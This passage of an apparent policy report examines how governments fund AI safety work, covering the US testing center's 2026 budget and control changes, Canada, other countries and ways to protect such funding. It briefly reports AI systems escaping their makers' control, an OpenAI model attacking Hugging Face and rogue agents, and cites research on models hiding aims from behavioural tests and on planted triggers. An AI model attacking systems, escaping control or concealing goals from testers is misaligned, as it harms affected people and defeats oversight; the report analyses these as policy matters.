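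The administration had some discretion over the center's funding and staffing. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses. The cap in the 2026 statement may have made officials wary of using either, but they could lend the center staff from other agencies without waiting for Congress.

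### Did the industry prefer to police itself?

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". They signed a voluntary pact and agreed to work with "independent auditors", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will check whether they comply. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role was left for government testing if companies were setting up their own evaluations or hiring outside firms. Any company that would rather choose its own auditor has an obvious reason to want the government's center to stay weak.

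But at least one large company has publicly asked for the opposite. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, OpenAI called for a stronger center in early June. By August it had asked policymakers to give the center more money. A company risks little by supporting the center, because the center can't regulate anyone. H.R. 9363 would keep it that way. Under the text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), companies would submit their models voluntarily, and the center would need their consent to publish what they shared. No level of government could use that information to regulate the companies' related activities.

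So the industry's preferences may help explain why the center has so little power. They don't explain its budget well, because Congress settled on $10 million more than two years before the September pact. The known lobbying was also about other things. Transformer reports that people close to Trump pressed for industry-friendly terms when the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but that dispute was over market access, not the center's funding. Companies might still lobby in private against what they support in public.

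### Did the money go to security and science instead?

The administration's defence plans for fiscal 2027 include $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is 4,600 times the center's appropriation, though it is only a request.

| Item | Amount | Kind of figure | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
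| US center | $10 million | Appropriated, fiscal 2026 | Testing models, standards |
| US center | $27 million | Requested, fiscal 2027 | The same, with more emphasis on competition |
| NIST's AI work, including the center | $73 million | Requested, fiscal 2027 | Measurement, standards, testing |
| Genesis Mission | $293 million | Offered in March 2026 | Using AI to speed up science |
| NSF's AI research | $655 million | Requested, fiscal 2027 | University research and education |
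| Pentagon AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Requested, fiscal 2027 | Government-owned AI infrastructure |

These figures do not prove that security spending crowded out the center. The Pentagon's money comes from separate legislation, so cancelling a military data center would not free money for NIST. But the government was willing to request $46 billion for AI with a military use, so a general reluctance to spend on AI does not explain the center's small budget.

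The Genesis Mission funds research done with AI, but it is easy to mistake for safety funding because officials defend the two in similar language. Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is to connect supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through AI, aiming to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Darío Gil, who leads the mission, warns that the country must not fall behind China. The first $293 million is for teams that apply AI to problems in fields such as nuclear energy and biotechnology. That work may be useful, but it will reveal little about how AI systems fail. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* puts the mission under the heading of a "race" that the country intends to win, so its stated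 purpose and the state's interest are the same.

The NSF matters more for safety because it is the largest federal funder of university research in computer science. The administration asked to cut its budget from $8.75 billion to just under $4.0 billion. The NSF expects it could then fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. AI would get less than in 2025, even though it was one of the agency's priorities. A project on misaligned behaviour with no commercial or military sponsor would have few other federal agencies to apply to.

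The cut would also change who gets money. Eric Yu, an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Liu that many professors with a Chinese background rely on the NSF because its money comes on "more neutral" terms. Appointees can now intervene in individual grants, and in April 2026 Trump dismissed all 22 members of the NSF's governing board. The administration's budget requests favour defence and applied science over the open competition that foreign-born researchers and critics can most easily enter. These budget plans are still only requests, and Congress may not agree to them.

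Some of the agencies' existing programmes are relevant to safety, but agency totals don't show how much money they receive. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme has funded university research on keeping systems that learn from data within stated safety limits. DARPA's GARD programme developed defences against inputs designed to fool a model, and IARPA's TrojAI programme worked on detecting hidden triggers that someone had planted in a model. GARD and TrojAI both assume an attacker, but a method that finds a planted trigger might also help find sabotage that a model learned on its own. An auditor would have to read the individual awards to tell which work applies to safety.

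### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

While the appropriation stood still, control over testing moved quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removes the center's new director after four days |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 assigns classified cyber testing to the Treasury and two security agencies |
| June | Officials tell the center to stop publishing its assessments |
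| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence |
| By early November | The center's officials report informally to the White House |

Collin Burns, the director removed in April, was a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also done the job since then.

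The June order set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber-attacks and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government early access to a new model, and the order creates no licensing requirement, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order assigned the testing to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks. The NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

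There is a decent case for this arrangement, because the NSA has more cyber experts than the center could hire for $10 million and knows what foreign hackers are trying to do. But its expertise is narrower than the center's original subject, and the order gave it a process for measuring cyber capability but no equivalent for misaligned behaviour.

A week after the order, the Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. The Journal linked the pause to fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. Those fears would justify leaving details out of a report, but they are a weaker reason for publishing no reports at all. The UK institute had released findings on Mythos within days. The administration's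 budget request, two months earlier, had included money for publishing evaluations.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter dated 26 June and released on 30 June, asking the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026). He supported the NSA's new role and argued that openness gave the United States an advantage, because the center's reports had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's. A government that cared only about its image would have kept publishing those reports. Stopping them too suggests caution, or a dispute within the administration over who controls the findings, more than an effort to flatter American industry.

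Members of Congress were still asking for an explanation in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. A short pause while agencies worked out new rules would have been reasonable, but after five months, American disclosure is worse than Britain's. Disclosure is also the part of the American pattern that moved furthest from a public purpose.

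The Super Intelligence Force moved authority higher still, because its leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff. They are the intelligence director, Jay Clayton; the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson; and the head of the federal personnel office, Scott Kupor. Their task is to keep America ahead in AI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks these appointments frame model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. But the force isn't purely a security body, since Ferguson's agency protects consumers, and Trump said the force would talk to public interest groups.

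Other people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center needs more prominence. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the government acted against them, with little effect on the decision.

Control over testing has changed faster than funding partly because a president can change who runs the tests in an afternoon, while a larger appropriation requires an act of Congress. The changes in control still weren't neutral, since nothing forced the White House to move authority before the money arrived.

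### The argument after Hugging Face

Until July, most people who wanted more money for the center cited rivals and criminals as the reason. In April, House members urged full funding for NIST to maintain "the United States' edge", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

At a hearing the next day, Obernolte spoke of "the loss of control at OpenAI" and said it showed how urgent the center's work was, according to FedScoop. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the center could use more resources, mainly to recruit people who would earn much more at a company. The attack had given lawmakers a reason to fund the center that didn't depend on China or on anyone's bad intentions. That reason was closer to the purpose set in 2023 than anything in the budget request.

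It didn't change the figure, however. Obernolte had already proposed $100 million in June and still thought in July that the center would need about that much. The committee had approved its bill four weeks before the disclosure, and the bill doesn't deal directly with the problem he described. Its list of threats covers stolen models, tampering and users who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The bill also covers research on reliability and on how models work inside, so the center could study misaligned behaviour, but the text doesn't mention such behaviour by name.

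The bill would bring some stability. Congress would get a yearly report on the center's budget, goals and measures of success, and if Congress published it, outsiders could compare it with the center's spending. The center's director could advise the National Security Council directly. But the bill says only that the director "may" publish assessments, so an order like the one in June would still be possible. The bill also doesn't protect a director from removal after four days, and it caps the number of specially paid experts at 15. Obernolte tried to remove that cap, then left it in place for the time being.

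### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats by Steptoe's count of the races called by mid-month. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses, including H.R. 9363 and the Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), a related bill that two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February. Both bills have bipartisan support, so members could reintroduce them, but the committee work would have to start again.

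The appropriation is also unsettled. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a regular budget, and a temporary law keeps most spending at the 2026 level until 11 December. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants to leave the main decisions to the new Congress.

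Republican appropriators in the Senate have already departed from the president's request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* sets out $8.8 billion for the NSF, which would undo the proposed cut, and $1.1 billion for NIST. The total for NIST doesn't determine the center's share, as the $55 million for AI in 2026 showed.

The White House budget office wants the next temporary funding law, which would run to 31 March, to make exceptions for programmes that can't wait. The exceptions Akin describes include NASA's moon programme, missile defence, munitions and submarines. If Congress agrees and makes no exception for the center, the center will have received about $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year. Its two-year loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so unless some of that money is left, the center now has a third less funding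 than when OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face.

The record so far shows no funding response to evidence of risk, but budgets are slow, and the final 2027 appropriation will be the first that could reflect the attack. Congress greatly increased biodefence funding in the first full budget it passed after the anthrax letters of 2001. The administration already wanted $27 million for the center before the attack, so only a larger final sum would suggest that Congress had responded to it.

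## Other governments: what smaller funders seek

Canada started its AI safety institute on even less money than the US center gets. Like most governments, it has few leading AI developers at home and can usually test an unreleased model only if a foreign company agrees. A government in that position might fund AI safety mainly to join the bodies where others write the standards, without caring much what the research finds. Canada has published enough about its spending to check that suspicion in some detail.

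### Canada's forty to one

The Canadian institute opened on 12 November 2024 inside the industry ministry. It was to study the risks of advanced AI and develop ways to reduce them, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Ministers were worried about disinformation, cyber-attacks and election interference. The innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, also gave an economic reason. According to The Logic, he told reporters that the institute would build trust and encourage people to adopt AI, which would raise productivity.

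The Prime Minister of Canada (2024) had announced the institute that April as part of a C$2.4 billion package "to secure Canada's AI advantage". The institute got C$50 million and computing got C$2 billion. Both sums cover five years, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024* confirms for the computing money, so the comparison is fair:

C$2,000 million ÷ C$50 million = 40

Canada planned to spend C$400 million a year on computing and C$10 million a year on its safety institute. The institute's share of the package was about 2%, the same as the share for retraining workers whose jobs AI might disrupt.

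A ratio of 40 to 1 doesn't prove neglect, because computers cost more than researchers and safety researchers need computers too. The government also said openly that it wanted growth from most of the package. But the small safety part included another C$5.1 million for enforcing a proposed AI law, and the bill died when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. His successor's AI minister, Evan Solomon, doesn't plan to revive it, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

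In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026), the Canadian government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) puts the strategy's initial funding at C$2.7 billion, so the institute's share was again about 2%. The institute also kept "Safety" in its name.

More than half of the institute's original money, C$27 million, goes to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds projects proposed by researchers. The National Research Council runs separate projects on subjects the government chooses. By late 2025 CIFAR had announced ten small grants and two larger projects, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). One of the larger projects is about fake evidence in the courts, and the other about AI models that treat speakers of some dialects worse than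 others. The National Research Council had started 13 projects, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

These topics fit the institute's 2024 purpose fairly well, and they include the kind of bias research that British ministers dropped. Tech Policy Press' *Initial takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute launch* identifies two risks in the institute's brief: synthetic content, and systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. The two larger projects deal with synthetic content and bias, so oversight seems to have been a lower priority.

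### A safety grant for a national champion

Canada then promised far more for oversight outside the institute. In September 2026 it and Germany pledged up to C$300 million to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. Canada's share is C$150 million, three times the institute's first five-year budget. LawZero wants its "Scientist AI" to act as a guardrail for companies' AI agents. A government concerned only about misaligned behaviour could easily have funded the same project.

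Ministers mostly gave other reasons. In the announcement by LawZero (2026), Solomon cited "sovereign AI capacity", the Canadian industry minister cited good jobs, and their German counterpart cited technological sovereignty. LawZero will build its computing centre in Canada with two Canadian companies and open an office in Berlin. Canada's national strategy puts LawZero in its chapter on "Canadian champions", next to the language-model company Cohere, but puts the institute in the chapter on protecting Canadians.

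Canada's grant to LawZero fits both the stated purpose and the national interest, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Canada has also paid for work abroad, but it contributed only C$1 million to Britain's Alignment Project. Some of the difference is because LawZero needs expensive computers and most Alignment Project teams don't. I suspect some of the rest is because LawZero is in Canada.

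LawZero chose to be a non-profit to keep its work free from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Avoiding government pressure will be harder with two governments as major funders. The grant agreements would show whether either government can influence what LawZero studies or publishes.

Canada's latest payment to its institute is easier to connect to a danger. On 3 December 2026 Solomon announced C$2 million for research on defending against AI-enabled cyber-attacks. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that an apparent attack on federal systems a few days earlier had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Officials had probably planned the payment before that attack, but Solomon said such attacks were already common.

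### Europe, Asia and Australia

**The European Union** has more power over AI developers than any of the safety institutes. Its AI Office, launched in early 2024, regulates the whole European market and has an AI safety unit, according to Araujo and colleagues. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models, so a company can't simply refuse to cooperate. In 2025 the office invited bids to help assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, manipulation and loss of control. The Commission also wants a stronger European AI industry, and its 2025 AI Continent Action Plan is largely about computing power and getting businesses to use AI.

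France also has its own institute, INESIA. Araujo and colleagues expected France to put more weight on innovation than the first institutes had. When the government created INESIA in January 2025, it put the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's department for business in charge, so security and industry both have a direct say in its work.

**Japan** founded its institute in February 2024 to survey AI safety, examine ways of testing models and help write standards. It announced that the institute would not do research and development, and planned to rely on foreign partners for much of the underlying research. The institute has since published guides to testing AI systems and to "red-teaming", in which testers play the attacker. Japan had led the Hiroshima Process, the G7's talks on AI rules, in 2023, so it was already seeking a voice in international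 standards. Its 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote the technology, and the government says it wants Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

**South Korea** opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 within a state electronics research institute. The safety institute tests models and studies risks, and has promised to help Korean companies deal with safety problems that could hold them back in foreign markets. A law that took effect in January 2026 gave it a firmer legal basis. The government says it aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers.

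In May 2024, **Singapore** made the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre dating from 2022, its AI safety institute. Araujo and colleagues couldn't yet tell in their study that year whether the centre's work had changed. It has since helped lead joint tests with the Americans and the British, and has written about how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. Singapore promotes itself as a place where companies from anywhere can do business safely, and trusted testing methods support that.

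**Australia** had no AI safety institute when it began attending international meetings of such institutes in 2024. Its national science agency, CSIRO, funded research on synthetic content. In November 2025 the government announced an institute to advise ministers and regulators on risks from advanced AI, and planned to open it in early 2026. The institute now exchanges expertise on testing with its Canadian counterpart under a partnership listed in Canada's strategy.

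**India** announced its institute in January 2025, as a network of universities and other partners. Its projects have dealt with bias, privacy, deepfakes and methods that make a model forget something it has learned. India's main aims are to build models for its own languages and to use AI in fields such as health and farming. The budget for its national AI programme, approved in 2024, set aside about 44% for computing and 0.2% for "safe and trusted AI", a smaller share than Canada set aside for safety.

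### China

China pays for AI safety research mainly through general science funding and state-backed laboratories. The National Natural Science Foundation has a large research plan on explainable AI, which aims to make deep learning more robust and easier to explain. The plan describes this work as meeting the country's major strategic needs. In late 2023 the foundation asked for proposals on generative AI, including work on the value alignment and safety of large models. City governments support laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing that build models and study their risks.

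Counting this money from outside is close to impossible. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a grant for AI *anquan* could pay for research on misaligned behaviour, protection against hackers or censorship. "Alignment" is ambiguous too, because a method that makes a model obey its developers can also help make its output reflect "core socialist values", as China's rules for public chatbots have required since 2023. An analyst would have to read what each project produced, but work for the army or the security services may never be published. The laboratories' budgets also don't separate safety from other spending.

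It has also been unclear which body speaks for China. Araujo and colleagues looked at a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in 2024 and found little government involvement. It had an English website but no Chinese one, and they couldn't tell whether the network had prompted any of its members' listed projects. It looks like an organisation for talking to foreigners. In February 2025, several leading Chinese institutions presented a new association as the country's counterpart to the safety institutes. That July, the government proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

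Chinese safety research may still be sincere, since a state that fears losing control of its own systems has good reason to fund work on control. But outsiders can judge only the papers, which don't show what share of the money went into them.

### A network that dropped "safety"

The US commerce secretary launched an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. The United States chaired the network, and the other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set itself four tasks: researching risks, developing common testing methods, developing shared approaches to interpreting the results, and helping more countries take part.

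The members and several private donors also pledged "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, meaning fake or AI-generated images, sound and text. NIST's *FACT SHEET* lists the pledges, which add up to that total only if you count a single year of the South Korean and Australian money.

| Donor | Counted once, $ million | Whole pledge, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | 3.8 | 3.8 |
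| Knight Foundation | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 7.2 over four years |
| Australia | 1.42 | 1.42 a year, no end date |
| AI Safety Fund (companies and philanthropies) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Omidyar Network | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 11.27 | At least 16.67 |

South Korea's full pledge was the largest, nearly twice the American one. Private donors supplied 38% of the headline sum, and the United States pledged a third. The American money was for USAID's partner countries and only partly for synthetic content. It was soon in doubt, because President Trump froze foreign aid in January 2025 and closed USAID that summer.

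The partners got synthetic content as their shared subject. Fake sexual images and fraud harm a lot of people, and a team can study them without access to an unreleased model, but synthetic content wasn't among the five areas that O'Brien and colleagues' experts ranked highest. On the same day, the United States set up an American-only task force, with the Pentagon and the NSA among its members, to test models for the more sensitive nuclear, biological and cyber risks.

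In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain took over as coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a closer focus on measuring what AI systems can do, partly because public trust helps people adopt them.

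The new remit is narrower but still useful for safety, since managing a danger requires measuring it. It leaves open whether a test has to be about danger at all, a question that would have been harder to leave undecided in a network with "safety" in its name. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that people at the December meetings didn't settle whether evaluators should start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing they measure could lead to harm. Some pointed out that many tests, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk.

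In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which is for independent testers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping results comparable. The members plan to work on testing AI agents next.

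### Who gets in

A network based on capacity to do safety work should include every country with strong AI laboratories and few others, while one based on closeness to the US and UK governments should include friendly countries even if they have little to contribute. Most members would qualify on either basis, so only countries that meet just one of the criteria help show which explains membership.

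Kenya and Australia had no institute when they joined, but "government mandated offices" were also eligible under the founding statement. Australia is an old American ally, and the United States had named Kenya a major non-NATO ally five months before the first meeting. China, which has some of the world's best AI laboratories, isn't a member. India wasn't on the list of members in 2026 either, even though it had announced an institute the year before and hosted an AI summit at which the members planned to meet.

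That favours closeness only modestly. Singapore joined without a defence treaty with the United States. Germany and Italy have one through NATO, and both had signed the statement behind the network, yet CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists them only as potential members at the launch. They may have been content to let the EU represent them, though France joined separately. Kenya's membership also fits the stated aim of including countries at all levels of development. Outsiders also can't tell whether an absent country was turned away or never asked to join.

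Friendly relations may get a country admitted, but capacity seems to matter more once it has joined. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint test, and Canada and Australia lead the work on synthetic content. A government that wants to lead such projects needs people who can do the work.

### Influence or knowledge?

A government that wanted only influence would pay just enough to be invited and would talk about the money a lot. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. In September 2026 a reporter asked Solomon whether Canada was leading international efforts on AI safety. He said that its C$150 million for Bengio's work gave it a "very leading" role (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). Canada is also promoting a global "technology stability board", and its strategy renews funding for a standards programme partly to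 "shape global AI standards". Japan's decision to skip research and concentrate on standards also fits the pattern.

The same work often brings both influence and knowledge, and testing models in several languages is the best example. Canada has contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint tests led by Singapore and Britain. Suppose a model refuses 98 out of 100 dangerous requests in English but only 80 in Telugu. Anyone with a translation program can then get 20 answers instead of two, and the victims may well speak English. These numbers are invented, but the network's members agree that safeguards can work differently from one language to another. A large American laboratory might never run that test. A small institute can afford to, and the results help protect everybody and give the institute a place in the discussion.

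Shared methods serve both aims too. The first joint test, on a model from Meta, showed that small differences in method could change the results. If Canada and Singapore test the same model with different settings, neither can rely on the other's score, and each has to pay for all the testing it needs. An agreed method lets them divide the work. It also gives whoever wrote it some say in how companies test their products, though smaller members probably won't have much, since the network's first guide builds on an American one from NIST.

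The size of some payments also suggests that smaller funders want more than influence. Canada didn't need to spend C$150 million to keep its seat, and South Korea could have pledged one year instead of four. Canada's strategic interest is better described as domestic industry, since ministers wanted the safety research and wanted it done in Canada.

That could become a problem for the institute. Canada has announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, more than ten times what it promised LawZero. The institute has an agreement to work with Cohere on safety research, and it belongs to the ministry responsible for Canadian industry. If its testers found a serious flaw in Cohere's models, publishing it would add to public knowledge but could cost the government money. The government promised "transparent evaluations" in its strategy, and the institute has argued for as much openness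 as safety allows. Publishing a critical report on Cohere would be good evidence that the institute is committed to that openness.

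## Ways to keep safety funding to its purpose

Canada's promise to publish evaluations will be easy to keep until a report embarrasses a company the government has invested in. A programme's designers can make such promises harder to break, but they first have to decide whether to request the money on national security grounds.

### Asking for money as security

Supporters of the security label say it wins over politicians who would never vote for something called AI safety. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the US center's survival under a new name reflected support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's City Journal, argued that the center had the right focus and needed more capacity.

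The new name doesn't seem to have created this support. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) describes a bill to give the center a legal basis as a way to cement American leadership in AI. But according to MeriTalk, a Senate committee had already approved a version by voice vote in 2024, when the center still had "Safety" in its name. The new name may instead have protected the center from an administration that disliked the old one. The center kept its funding, and the White House later asked for more.

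The label's effect on budgets is also weaker than its supporters hope. The Institute for Progress points out that the $84 million it wants for the center would buy about one F-35A fighter, but Congress funds defence in a separate bill. In 1992, budget rules stopped Congress from moving defence money to civilian programmes, so campaigners for breast cancer research persuaded it to put $210 million for the research into the Army's budget.

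Britain's institute got a clear funding increase 20 months after it was renamed, and after AI models had been involved in security incidents. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had also asked for the increase, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). A security label may therefore help most after an incident has made ministers willing to spend.

Access to secret information is a better reason to use the label. Testers need secret government information to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons would work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes how government experts give the US center feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group. But only a few kinds of test need such help, and a study of why an AI agent ignores its instructions usually needs none. Transformer also found that OpenAI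 and Anthropic, in their documents for several new models, credited the UK institute with finding vulnerabilities but credited the US center with none. The UK institute also has intelligence partners, and far more money, so the comparison doesn't show that classified access is useless.

### What the label can cost

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China lets AI developers decide how much risk everyone else should accept. To call a system safe enough, engineers need a threshold, a level of risk above which somebody has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that in the United States, elected representatives, regulators and experts largely set these thresholds together, even for nuclear power during the Cold War.

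The choice of threshold can greatly change how many failures are allowed. Engineers grade safety equipment by how often it fails when needed. If a filter faced 100,000 dangerous requests, the lowest of four standard grades would let it miss between 1,000 and 10,000, and the highest between one and ten. Khlaaf and Myers West want the armed forces to apply their established safety standards to AI, and object to hastily weakening those standards. They also reject much of what AI researchers call safety, including alignment, so a government couldn't satisfy them just by funding more of that work.

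Spending records can't be used to test this objection, because budgets don't show what test result would be too dangerous. A programme can require every test report to include that limit, who chose it and when.

Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that military classification adds to the secrecy of AI companies. The halt to the US center's publications supports their warning, though the UK institute kept publishing after it took a security name. The British record is also evidence that security money doesn't always narrow research. Britain started the Alignment Project after the renaming, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The risk of narrowing is greater in the United States. According to the text published by the House Science Committee, H.R. 9363 would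 have the center work with the intelligence director and others to define the systems it covers by their "national or economic security implications".

The best-supported complaint is that civil harms lose attention. Amos Toh made this complaint to the Associated Press about the American appointments, and British ministers dropped bias from the institute's remit when they renamed it. The October 2026 package did include an additional £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's effects on jobs and living standards, according to HM Treasury. That compares with £415 million for security.

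A programme designer should ask for security money when the work needs secret information or when only a security budget has money available. Research on bias, ordinary failures and most misaligned behaviour is better funded through a civilian programme with its own budget line.

### Purpose, time and a reserved share

**A purpose written into law** stops a minister from quietly rewriting a programme's remit. It also makes the remit slow to update, and a law from 2023 might have missed the dangers of AI agents. The wording can also be so broad that it excludes nothing. H.R. 9363 would create a center to measure risks, help people share information about them and support "continued leadership" in AI. An official could justify almost any AI project as support for leadership. An auditor can check for this by counting the money that officials justify only by the broadest clause. The bill's protection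 is also temporary, since the section creating the center would expire after five years.

A law should also specify how much to spend on safety. American legislators expected the national nanotechnology programme, which began in the early 2000s, to fund enough research on health and environmental risks. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate requests GAO review of NNI* quotes a letter in which members of Congress were "extremely concerned" that it hadn't. They couldn't tell how much the agencies were spending on this research, so they asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to find out.

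**Multi-year funding** makes it harder for a government to punish an unwelcome finding in the next budget, and helps a programme hire people who want secure jobs. But it can keep a bad programme going, so it needs a review halfway through. In 2003 Congress set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and similar attacks, because companies wouldn't develop them without a reliable buyer. It later moved more than $2 billion to other uses. An auditor should compare the original schedule with what remained each year, since the announced total doesn't change when money is moved.

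**A reserved share** of funding protects research that no army or spy agency wants to fund. Research on how models work inside is a good candidate. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that haste, national competition and convenience favour tests of a model's behaviour. Such tests can't prove that a model has no hidden aim, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. They cite an experiment in which simple detectors that read a model's internal signals caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Independent testers don't usually have access to those signals, so a reserved share would need to come with access to them.

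One way to protect safety funding is to reserve a share of the research budget for it. The Human Genome Project used this approach for ethical, legal and social questions, with the NIH and the Department of Energy setting aside 3% to 5% of their genome budgets. The money created a new field, but critics complained that policymakers made little use of the results. A reserved share may also pay for weak projects if the field has too few good researchers.

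If governments reserve a share of AI research money for safety, what officials can count towards that share matters more than its size. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, suggests that agencies could move 5% to 10% of their AI research money to making AI reliable and secure. For the NSF's $655 million request, that would be $33 million to $66 million. But the category includes protecting computer hardware, so an agency could spend the whole share without funding any work on misaligned behaviour.

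Agencies can mislabel other research as safety research, as happened with nanotechnology. American agencies reported spending $37.7 million on research into its risks in fiscal 2006, about 3% of their nanotechnology research. GAO checked 119 of the projects and found that 22 weren't about those risks. Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. The 22 projects accounted for about a fifth of the money, so the true figure was closer to $30 million. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it counted a tool that uses AI to catch hackers as research on the dangers of AI.

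GAO recommended clearer reporting rules, and the White House science office broadly agreed. By 2010 the reported spending had risen to about $90 million, but for 18% of the projects GAO reviewed that year, it still wasn't clear that risk was the main subject. Better instructions evidently weren't enough, so someone outside the agency has to read the projects.

### Reviewers who don't answer to the funder

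Independent peer review makes it harder to give money to a weak applicant with good connections, though politicians can still steer the topics. The Army's breast cancer programme shows that peer review can work in a programme run by the military. In 1993 the Army asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, how to spend the money, and on its advice the programme adopted two rounds of review. Scientists and patient advocates score each proposal for quality, then a second panel chooses among the best so that the funded projects cover the field. Including patient advocates gave people with no military interest a say in what the Army funded.

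Some seats on the panels that review AI safety grants could go to people who would be harmed if an AI system failed, such as hospital managers or users of public services. Review takes months and uses scarce experts' time. It fails if officials ignore the panel's scores or write a call for proposals that keeps good applicants out. An auditor can look for grants awarded ahead of higher-scoring applications and for a drop in applications from strong teams.

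Peer review can't protect a programme's total funding. For fiscal 2025, Congress more than halved funding for the group of medical programmes that grew out of the Army's breast cancer research.

### Publishing results and awards

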